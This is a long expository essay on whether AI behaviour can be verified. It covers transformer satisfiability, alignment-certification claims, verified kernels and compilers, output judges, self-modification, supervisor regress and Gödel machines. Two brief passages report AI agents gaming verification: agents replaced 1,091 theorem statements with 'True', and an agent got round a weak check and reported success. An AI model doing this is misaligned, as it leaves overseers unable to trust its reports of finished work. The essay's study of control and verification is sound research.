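### Does any input make a transformer say yes?

Results about transformers themselves are more relevant. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformer encoders that read a whole text and answer yes or no without writing anything, as a spam filter might. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether any text makes a given encoder answer yes. Many safety questions have this form. For example, to verify that a filter never accepts a message with some forbidden pattern, one checks whether there is a message with that pattern that the filter accepts.

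An encoder halts on every text, so checking one text is easy. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved five theorems about searching all of them.

Satisfiability is undecidable for a class of idealised encoders with hardmax attention and exact arithmetic (Theorem 1). The proof uses a tiling problem. Given a set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, a starting tile and a final tile, the task is to fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The triangle may be of any size. Each row can represent one moment in the run of a Turing machine, so no algorithm can tell, for every set of tiles and rules, whether a valid tiling exists.

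The researchers write a tiling as a text, row by row, and build an encoder that accepts the text if and only if the tiling is valid. The encoder first calculates each tile's row and column from its position in the text. One attention head attends to the next tile, to check the rule for horizontal neighbours, and another attends to the tile in the same column one row further on, to check the rule for vertical ones. Four layers are enough. An algorithm that could tell whether such an encoder accepts at least one text would therefore solve the tiling problem, which no algorithm can do.

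Theorem 2 shows that the problem remains undecidable even if the bits used for each number grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. The largest numbers in the construction are sums of positions. For a text of a million tokens, these sums reach about 500 billion, which takes only 39 bits. But longer texts need more bits, so no fixed format is enough for all of them.

Theorem 3 limits the text to n tokens. Satisfiability is then decidable, because an algorithm can try every text up to that length, but it is still hard. For classes that include the encoders of Theorem 1, the problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against n itself, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. If we measure running time against the number of digits in n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

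Theorem 4 limits precision instead of length. It covers encoders with fixed-width arithmetic, hardmax or softmax attention, and positional encodings that repeat after a fixed distance. Because such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, any very long text it accepts contains passages that can be cut without changing the result. So if the encoder accepts any text at all, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. An algorithm can search all texts up to that length, so the problem is decidable, and the length bound places it in NEXPTIME.

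Theorem 5 drops the condition on how the encoder marks positions. With fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is still decidable, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. Decidability is therefore little help to anyone who wants a practical method that works on every encoder.

These undecidability proofs depend on hardmax, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether they would hold for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers too, even with two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. These transformers can use polynomials to compare how many times different tokens appear. For example, one could accept a text exactly when the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's. It would accept "aaabb", because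 9 = 2 × 4 + 1.

Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text requires deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. David Hilbert asked for a general method for this in 1900, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists. Here, too, precision must grow with the length of the text, because a fixed-width number eventually can't distinguish close proportions, such as 1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,001 a's out of two billion tokens.

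Bergsträßer and colleagues found a higher complexity for fixed-precision transformers than Theorem 5 guarantees, though in a somewhat different model. Their transformers use unique hard attention, in which each position draws information from exactly one other position, and can restrict attention to earlier positions. They proved that satisfiability for these transformers is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Checking whether two such transformers give the same answer on every text, as a company might want to do after compressing a model, is also EXPSPACE-complete. They left the complexity of these problems for fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work.

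The proof uses a small transformer that answers yes only to the written record of a very long count. The counter has 2^n bits and goes from all 0s to all 1s, while the transformer's size is polynomial in n. With n = 10, the counter has 1,024 bits, and the record is more than 10^308 tokens long. Nobody could ever write a text that long, and the transformer answers no to every shorter one, so for practical purposes it always answers no, and no test would show otherwise. The yes matters only for questions about texts of every length.

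### Agarwal's trilemma

The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses results like these to draw the much broader conclusion that formal certification of AI alignment is impossible over unlimited inputs under standard assumptions. It considers procedures that take an AI system and return "aligned" or "unaligned". Such a procedure is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three.

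Theorem 1 of the preprint states that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. For Turing-complete systems, this follows from Rice's theorem. For ordinary feedforward networks, Agarwal relies on the NP-hardness of verifying them, which rules out a fast method that is right about every network unless P equals NP. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not strictly Turing-complete, and that only the NP-hardness result applies to them, not the undecidability result.

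Theorem 2 states that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. A tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of tests there could be two systems that agree on all of them, one aligned and one not. The procedure must give both systems the same verdict, so to be sound it must reject both, including the aligned one.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has one parameter, θ. Given a number x between 0 and 1, the system returns 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no inputs in that range can't tell the two systems apart.

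However, Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system itself, not just its answers to test inputs. A procedure that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is therefore sound, complete and very fast. Even a tester who cannot see θ needs only one input, 0.05. If the system returns 1, θ is below 0.05, and if it returns 0, θ is 0.05 or more. Only a system with θ exactly 0.05 would get the wrong verdict. Agarwal derives a minimum share of wrongly rejected systems for any number of tests, but the derivation puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned in a gap that the tests left, whereas a real tester would know the boundary before choosing the tests.

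The preprint's own experiment also shows that procedures can do more than test inputs. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to return at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square, then checked it with interval bound propagation. This method takes a range of values for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive about those covering 64% or more. Every certified region contains infinitely many points, which the method covered without testing them one at a time.

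Agarwal treats the failure on the full square as the gap that Theorem 2 predicts. A more likely cause is that the calculated ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property everywhere in the square, in which case no sound procedure could have certified it.

Theorem 2 does hold for people who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies. If they test a billion prompts and every reply is harmless, some possible model would give the same billion replies but a harmful reply to another prompt. This limit is unrelated to computability, since it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. It disappears, at least in principle, for anyone who can analyse the model's weights.

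Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which inputs it covers, what it guarantees about them and what it leaves out. This is good advice whether or not the trilemma holds. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but that figure came from an internal set of prompts and does not limit how the model responds to other prompts.

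### Agents with files and tools

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web, editing a file or running code. Some agents have no set stopping time. If an agent is universal, its universality can come from different parts of the system.

A language-model agent can save its work to files, clear its context window and read the files again later. The model can then act as a Turing machine's instruction table and the files as its tape. If storage is unlimited, the fixed context window no longer limits the agent's memory.

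Summaries are a weaker substitute for files because a summary has to fit into the window, so it can't give a model unlimited memory. But a model that writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary alone can produce reasoning whose total length far exceeds the window. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small models to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. The models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept everything in one text failed beyond a certain length.

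A tool that runs code is a simpler source of universality. An agent that runs any Python program it receives is universal, even if its language model only passes the program to the interpreter. No general method can predict, for every program, what such an agent will eventually report, but the same is true of the interpreter alone.

In practice, disk space limits the size of an agent's files, and time limits and budgets stop most runs. An agent with a one-terabyte disk and a fixed model is a finite machine, so the 2^m argument applies and questions about its behaviour are decidable, though exhaustive search would take far too long to answer them. If the agent must stop after an hour, running a copy can show what it will do, provided the copy gets the same files, web pages and messages.

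If an agent has no deadline, there can still be questions about its behaviour that nobody can answer. For example, a user could tell it to run the same search as GOLDBACH and send an email if it finds a counterexample.

Developers can avoid the question by limiting what the agent can do. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into actions. If that program has no way to send email, the agent won't send any, whatever the model writes. The limit has to cover every tool, though, because an agent with internet access and a Python interpreter can write its own email program. A bug in the surrounding software could also let the agent get around the limit. Such a bug is a serious security problem, but engineers can find and fix it.

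### Why a second run may give a different reply

Running a copy predicts what the original will do only if both runs give the same result, and with language models they often don't. Most chatbots draw each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time.

A copy of a model will make the same choices as the original if it receives the same random draws and nothing else differs. When the draws are unknown, people can still estimate how likely a behaviour is by running the model many times, but they can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 1,000 runs on average, there is about a 5% chance that 3,000 runs will all be harmless.

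A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when it always picks the top-scoring token. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that the result of floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use to handle fractions, can depend on the order of the calculations. In the common 64-bit format, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 equals 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) equals 0, because the 1 is too small to change −10^20. Hardware that divides a long sum among many processors may add the terms in a different order on each run.

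The resulting differences are usually tiny. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. That token then becomes part of the input for every later choice, so the two replies may have little in common after that. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, though this usually makes the model slower. Neither this problem nor random sampling is related to undecidability. A program that flips a coin and prints the result is just as hard to predict exactly, even though it always halts.

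## Can programs be written so that their behaviour is provable?

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people only need to verify the programs they run. Programmers can write programs whose behaviour is easy to prove, and a checker can reject any program it cannot verify. People have built compilers and operating-system kernels with machine-checked proofs. Such proofs need an exact statement of the property being proved, which is much harder to write for an AI system than for a compiler.

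### Admitting programs instead of classifying them

A bank that lends only to people with a payslip doesn't have to work out which other applicants would have repaid. It turns away some good borrowers, which is acceptable if it still serves the customers it needs. Pérez-Acle analyses the gatekeeping of programs in a similar way, using three sets. P contains every program that complies with a rule, O contains the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, and A contains the programs that it does admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if

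O ⊆ A ⊆ P

In words, it admits everything in O and nothing outside P. It is free to refuse complying programs that are not in O.

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 gives the condition under which this is possible. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can succeed exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be confirmable. A smaller O allows more choices of A, but when O equals P, A must equal P too, and the gatekeeper must again classify every program.

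Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, and O contains only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, such as "load 12, return it". None of these programs breaks the rule, and a gatekeeper can recognise them from their text, so it can admit exactly the programs in O. A more permissive gatekeeper could admit every program whose text contains neither the forbidden operation nor any way of creating one.

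GOLDBACH is a program that performs the forbidden operation if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether GOLDBACH is in P, but both gatekeepers reject it without having to settle that question, because it isn't in O.

A gatekeeper that admits only two-instruction programs has no practical use. The problem is to find a set A whose membership a computer can check and that includes the programs people want to run.

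### Languages in which every program halts

One approach is to restrict the programming language. Coq (now called Rocq) and Agda accept a program only if they can verify that it halts on every input. A reply to *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* cites such languages as evidence that machine-generated proofs of halting are in everyday use.

The basic test is simple. A program may call itself only on a smaller part of its input:

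```
LENGTH(list):
    if list is empty: return 0
    else:             return 1 + LENGTH(list without its first item)

COLLATZ(n):            # n is 1 or more
    if n = 1:          return 0
    else if n is even: return 1 + COLLATZ(n / 2)
    else:              return 1 + COLLATZ(3n + 1)
```

Coq accepts LENGTH because the list gets shorter with each call and must eventually become empty. It rejects COLLATZ because 3n + 1 is larger than n. COLLATZ may well halt on every input, but nobody has proved it. When halting is less obvious, a programmer can supply a proof that some quantity shrinks with each call.

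A programmer can also add a step limit, which Coq users call fuel:

```
COLLATZ_FUEL(n, fuel):
    if fuel = 0:       return OUT OF FUEL
    else if n = 1:     return 0
    else if n is even: return 1 + COLLATZ_FUEL(n / 2, fuel - 1)
    else:              return 1 + COLLATZ_FUEL(3n + 1, fuel - 1)
```

Apart from details such as how to add 1 to OUT OF FUEL, Coq accepts this version because the fuel decreases with each call. The two versions give the same result whenever there is enough fuel.

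Coq and Agda have this restriction because people also use them to check proofs. A proof in these languages is itself a program, and without the restriction an endless loop could pass as a proof of a false statement.

### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, works with ordinary programming languages. A sound analyser reports "unknown" when it can't establish a property. For example, if x is a whole number from 0 to 9 and a program calculates 100 / (x × x + 1), an analyser that tracks ranges finds that x × x lies between 0 and 81. The divisor therefore lies between 1 and 82, so the program never divides by zero.

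The same analyser fails on 100 / (x − x + 1). It treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values, so it calculates that x − x lies between −9 and 9 and the divisor between −8 and 10. That range includes zero, so the analyser returns "don't know", although the divisor is always 1. A more precise analyser would handle this case, but every sound analyser will fail on others.

How often this happens depends on the property. Pérez-Acle's sound methods settled the question about the forbidden operation for nearly all very short programs. They settled whether the programs kept a secret in only 42.6% of the cases where he knew the correct answer.

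For each of four simple sound checkers, he also built a harmless program that the checker could never approve. The programs were only about 1,000 to 1,400 characters long. As expected from the proof, no checker approved the program built for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof. Checking is usually fast, even though finding the proof may take the supplier years. The recipient does not need to trust the supplier, because a faulty proof fails the check. If somebody proved Goldbach's conjecture, GOLDBACH could come with a proof and the recipient could safely run it.

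Linux uses a checker of this cautious kind for eBPF, a system that lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can filter network traffic, for example, but a faulty one could crash the computer. Before accepting a program, the verifier follows the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values each register could hold. It rejects the program if it can't rule out an illegal memory access, or if the analysis exceeds a fixed limit. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe code until the verifier accepts it. Security researchers have also found bugs in the verifier that let unsafe programs through.

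### Proofs about a kernel and a compiler

Proofs also exist for much larger programs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system kernel, that controls other programs' access to memory and devices. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is about 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line it covers. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct. An error in any of these could make the kernel misbehave without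 contradicting the proof.

CompCert, a compiler that translates C into assembly code, removes much of the need to trust a compiler. Its central theorem states that if CompCert successfully translates a program, the result does only what the original program allows. The theorem lets CompCert reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version had 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years.

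The part of CompCert that assigns variables to the processor's registers is unverified, but a verified checker examines each assignment and rejects faulty ones. This is a small-scale example of admission, since nobody has to predict what the unverified part will do.

Independent tests suggest that the proof made a practical difference. Csmith is a tool that looks for compiler bugs with random programs. Its developers, quoted on the seL4 project's website, said that as of early 2011 CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find an error that produced wrong code, despite about six years of processor time.

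### Proofs written by language models

Verified software has remained rare largely because experts had to write the proofs by hand. Language models now do much of this work. They often make mistakes, but a proof assistant such as Coq or Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a user does not have to trust the model that wrote it.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and the project took 102 days. The two researchers designed the overall approach and many intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to read the proofs. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could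 crash the kernel.

Their theorem concerns the exact bytes that the computer runs, so it does not depend on the compiler. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. It doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, or that one program cannot leak data to another.

No general procedure can confirm every violation of rules such as eventually answering or keeping secrets, but some programs can still be proved to follow them. In 2013 researchers proved that the seL4 operating system kernel, suitably configured, prevents unwanted flows of information between programs.

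Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, raised the share of proofs completed automatically from 47% to 60% on 280 verification tasks, 80 of them about Linux kernel code. Some of the statements may be unprovable, so the success rate on the provable ones may be higher. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run locally that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project.

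A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is what people meant. Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert from Coq to Lean, which took one expert about six weeks. Before most of the proof work began, an audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean would have accepted a proof of each one, because "True" is trivially provable. Further reviews compared the statements with the originals, and the finished translation proves all 4,908 required results.

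Even an accurate statement may cover less than it seems to. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than one gibibyte. The guarantee is useful, but two programs that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the library did not compress itself.

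*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software written and verified by AI agents, reports defects that survived proof. One encoder was correct for only one of its parameter sets. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success. The account also estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40.

### What halting languages leave out

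Languages that guarantee halting cannot express everything. For any such language whose accepted programs a computer can list, there is a function that some always-halting program computes but that no program in the language does. For programs that take and return whole numbers, the proof is another diagonal argument:

```
DIFFERENT(n):
    p = the n-th program that the language accepts
    return p(n) + 1
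```

DIFFERENT always halts, because every program in the list does. Suppose program number 50 in the list computed the same function. On input 50, it would have to return its own result plus 1, which is impossible. The same applies to every other program in the list, so none of them computes DIFFERENT. Since DIFFERENT works by running the language's own programs, the language cannot express an interpreter for all of them either.

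This loss has little practical importance. If an ordinary program finishes within 10^100 steps on every input, a Coq program can simulate it for up to 10^100 steps and return the same results. Coq can therefore compute anything a real computer could finish computing. It leaves out only functions whose running time exceeds every limit Coq can express.

A second cost concerns length. Manuel Blum's size theorem, published in 1967, implies that some programs become enormously longer in a restricted language. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. Some function then has a program of some length m in a universal language, while every program for it in the halting language is longer than f(m). A small change to DIFFERENT shows why:

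```
DIFFERS_FROM_SHORT(n):
    p = the n-th program that the language accepts, shortest first
    if p has more than N characters: return 0
    else:                            return p(n) + 1
```

Only finitely many programs have N characters or fewer, so DIFFERS_FROM_SHORT returns 0 for all but finitely many inputs. A program in the halting language can therefore compute the same function by storing the exceptions in a table. But the function differs from every accepted program of up to N characters when given that program's own number, so any program for it in the halting language must have more than N characters.

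If N is 10^100, such a program would have more characters than the observable universe has atoms. DIFFERS_FROM_SHORT would fit in an ordinary file, because it contains only an interpreter for the halting language, a few extra lines and the number N. Replacing N with the result of a fast-growing calculation makes the gap in length as large as f requires.

Fuel again shows why programmers are unlikely to notice this explosion in length. If DIFFERS_FROM_SHORT finished within 10^100 steps on every input, a short Coq program could simulate it with that limit as fuel. Blum's theorem rules this out, so DIFFERS_FROM_SHORT must take longer than that on some inputs. The explosion doesn't affect programs that people can realistically run to the end. In practice, the main drawbacks are the labour of writing specifications and proofs, and the safe programs that a conservative checker rejects.

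The fuel trick also shows how weak a halting guarantee is. A program that stops after 10^100 steps satisfies the guarantee, but would run too long for anyone to see it stop.

### Building AI from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose applying this approach to AI. The paper first appeared as a preprint titled *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge, a program that reads an AI's input and output and returns TRUE if the output is acceptable. Because Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether an AI always satisfies the judge, they conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems after training and instead build systems whose design guarantees that they always satisfy it.

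Their method starts with a finite set of models and operations that provably have the property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it. For example, one layer of a neural network always halts, so any finite stack of layers does too. Many other properties are harder to preserve. Two components might each be unable to reveal a whole password, but together reveal all of it because one gives the first half and the other gives the second.

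Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works for any model that halts:

```
FILTERED(i):
    o = MODEL(i)
    if JUDGE(i, o) = TRUE: return o
    else:                  return a default reply that JUDGE accepts
```

Every output of FILTERED satisfies the judge, whatever MODEL does internally. This requires no proof about MODEL beyond a guarantee that it halts and cannot affect the world before the judge has checked its output. CompCert's checker for register assignments works similarly, but it rejects a bad assignment instead of replacing it.

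The difference is that people can define a correct register assignment exactly. Melo and colleagues describe a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. A filter can guarantee that the estimate lies between 0 and 1, but the model could still return 0.99 for every picture of a dog. They concede that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

The halting guarantee contributes less than the paper's title suggests. If MODEL ran forever, FILTERED would never return an unacceptable output, because it would never return anything. Halting therefore makes the filter useful, but the judge prevents bad outputs. A timer can guarantee halting for almost any program, and developers already cap the length of language models' replies.

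Melo and colleagues write that ensuring that halting is decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length but false for inputs of unlimited length, and the always-halting programs that might return DEFECT are a counterexample.

Even with fixed lengths, a decidable question may take too long to answer. About 2^80 steps can be treated as tractable. A computer that checked 10^18 inputs per second could get through 2^80 inputs in about two weeks. That would cover every 80-bit input, but 80 bits are enough for only ten characters of ordinary text.

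They also suggest giving the AI an objective in which the penalty for continuing grows until it outweighs any possible reward. An AI that pursued this objective perfectly and was able to stop would eventually do so. But whether a trained AI really pursues its assigned objective is the problem they set out to solve. They also propose a counter that switches the system off regardless of its goals.

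Guaranteed halting also does not prevent harm before the program stops. An agent with a one-hour limit could delete a company's files in its first minute. A judge that checked each action before the agent carried it out could prevent this even if the agent ran indefinitely, but it would have to detect harmful actions, including harmful combinations of steps that look harmless individually. Melo and colleagues call guaranteed halting only a starting point and state that it does not guarantee alignment.

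### Could a superintelligence be built this way?

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted classes of programs as a way to contain a superintelligence. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. They regard this generality as unavoidable.

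The programming language is not much of an obstacle to proof. seL4 is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language, and researchers proved that it meets its specification. Coq's restriction would not exclude any computation that a superintelligence could finish on real hardware. CSER notes that programmers can write code to be transparent and easier to verify. The range of inputs need not prevent a proof either, since a proof can cover untested inputs.

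Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also questions the mathematical premise. He argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral are decidable for arbitrary machines.

The xv6 theorem is the most direct answer, because it covers a computer that runs arbitrary programs. If a user starts an unverified program inside a sandbox, the theorem guarantees that the kernel's own rules will still hold and that the program won't modify any files except those it was given access to when it started. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved, subject to their assumptions about the hardware, that the kernel would block certain actions whatever the program tried, so they did not have to predict what it would do.

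However, these guarantees concern events inside a computer, which people can define exactly. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm to humans, and a larger budget for proofs would not supply one. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when no theorem makes them unpredictable, and regards this as a great potential source of risk. The xv6 sandbox has the same limitation, because its theorem allows a sandboxed program to print any text on the screen and does not cover what someone who reads it might do.

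## Does self-modification bring the impossibility back?

The proofs about seL4, CompCert and xv6 concern programs whose code stays the same. If an AI system could rewrite its own code, a proof about one version might not hold for the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that nobody can therefore certify that a truly general AI will stay safe. The preprint's claims about self-modification are separate from its argument about hardware of every finite size, which uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

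### Rice's theorem applied to the next version

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a computable map, Φ, from programs to programs. If x is the system's program today, Φ(x) is its program after one modification and Φ(Φ(x)) after two. His Theorem 7 states that no algorithm can determine, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe).

The theorem requires that if two programs compute the same thing, their versions modified by Φ do too. A program that never returns anything must count as unsafe, and Φ must leave it unsafe. Φ must also make at least one safe program, q, unsafe.

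The proof can use the same reduction as Rice's theorem. Given a machine T and an input w, let B be the program that runs T on w and then does whatever q does. If T halts on w, B computes what q computes, so B is safe and Φ(B) is not. If T runs forever, B never returns anything, so B and Φ(B) are both unsafe. An algorithm that could always decide whether Φ changes a program's safety status would therefore solve the halting problem.

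Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions in his Corollary 4. The first is that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system known to be safe will also be safe. The second is that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he classes as narrow AI, not general AI. He adds that this doesn't mean self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Programs that keep changing and stay safe

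Theorem 7 is correct, but neither conclusion follows from it. The hard part in the proof is telling whether B is safe today. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it answers every request, and the modification removes every answer except the one to request 0. No safe program stays safe after that, so anyone who knows that a program is safe today can predict that its next version will be unsafe.

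The first conclusion holds for some other rules and modifications. Suppose the rule is "never return 13" and the modification adds 1 to every answer. Let B be a program that runs T on w and then returns 12. B is safe whether or not T halts, because it returns either 12 or nothing. After the modification, B returns 13 if and only if T halts on w. So even when a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can always tell whether this modification will make it unsafe.

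The second conclusion fails in the same example. A program that always returns 20 will return 21 after one modification, 22 after two, and so on. Its behaviour keeps changing, but it will never return 13, which can be proved in one line. This is still true if the rule also requires an answer to every request, and with that requirement the example meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. As with Rice's theorem, it can be possible to prove something about a particular program even though no method works for every program.

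Adding 1 to every answer is hardly self-improvement. A more useful system could propose its own changes but accept only those that come with a proof:

```
NEXT(x):
    run x for up to an hour to get a new version y and a proof
    if the proof establishes that y obeys the rule: return y
    else:                                           return x
```

If the axioms are true, NEXT never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Theorem 7 applies only when at least one safe program becomes unsafe, so it does not cover NEXT. The system will miss any improvement for which it finds no proof, just as a cautious gatekeeper turns away some harmless programs.

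Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this. He writes that the impossibility "simply does not apply" when designers restrict the system to a small set of permitted changes, although the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. He is more sceptical about proofs, because he thinks rechecking each new version is not guaranteed in general to give a correct result. But a proof checker's approval is correct whenever its axioms are true and the checker has no bugs. Nobody can guarantee that the system will find a proof, but if it doesn't, it can keep its current version.

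He also points out that a system that starts running its new version before the check finishes will act without a certificate for a while. NEXT avoids this by checking first, though the system has to wait for the result.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on never produces a certificate. A supervisor weaker than the system below it can represent only part of that system's behaviour and may miss a violation in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent all of that behaviour must be universal. If it also modifies itself, Theorem 7 applies to it too, and nobody can be sure that it will remain a good supervisor. Each added supervisor needs a certificate of its own, so the system at the top is always uncertified.

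He applies this to scalable oversight, the search for ways people or weaker AIs could supervise stronger ones. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

His theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a universal program need not. A Python interpreter can run any Python program without changing its own code. If the top supervisor's code is fixed, people need to verify it only once. The supervisor also need not be as capable as the system it supervises. For example, the proof assistant Lean can check proofs it could never have found.

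The argument about weak supervisors depends on Gumbau Mezquita's narrow model of them as testers who see only a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. In one example, version t of a system behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and incorrectly on all larger inputs. If the testers use inputs 0 to t at stage t, every version passes, although all are unsafe. But a supervisor who read the code would find the violation immediately.

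The regress is a more realistic worry when the supervisor is a language model that its developers keep retraining, because tests of last month's model may not apply to this month's. But debate and similar proposals are mainly meant to make undetected misbehaviour less likely, and a theorem that rules out certificates does not show that they fail to do so.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gives a detailed design for a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning program, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and what its designers know about the environment. A utility function, u, measures success, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

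The proof searcher tries out short programs that construct proofs. These programs can add statements to a proof only in permitted ways, such as by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the current contents of part of the machine's memory. This prevents invalid steps. The searcher is looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the current program)

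Once the machine has such a proof, it switches to the new program if there is still time. The new program may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers the possibility that the machine might find an even better rewrite later if it kept running its current program, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal.

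His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. They also need to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware wrongly.

Schmidhuber accepts that in some situations no useful rewrite is provable, and that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. But he points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some proofs may also be easy. For example, the machine might prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the brief interruption, without calculating the exact utility of either option.

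A proof of higher utility is a proof of safety only if the utility function captures safety, so the designers still have to define what they want. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a good objection to a proof that a medical plan will help patients, but it has less force against a proof that a program contains no instruction for sending email, because that proof depends on the code, not on a model of the outside world.

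### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own axioms

There is a harder problem when the new version will also act on proofs. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has proved from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A wants to replace itself with a faster agent, B, that uses the same axioms and follows the same policy. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves it safe. To conclude that the action really will be safe, A needs to prove this:

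If T proves "this action is safe", then this action is safe.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that T can prove the statement only if T already proves "this action is safe", even though the statement seems harmless to anyone who trusts T. So A can't use T to justify trusting B's proofs in general. A could check each of B's actions itself, but then it would have to do the work it was delegating to B.

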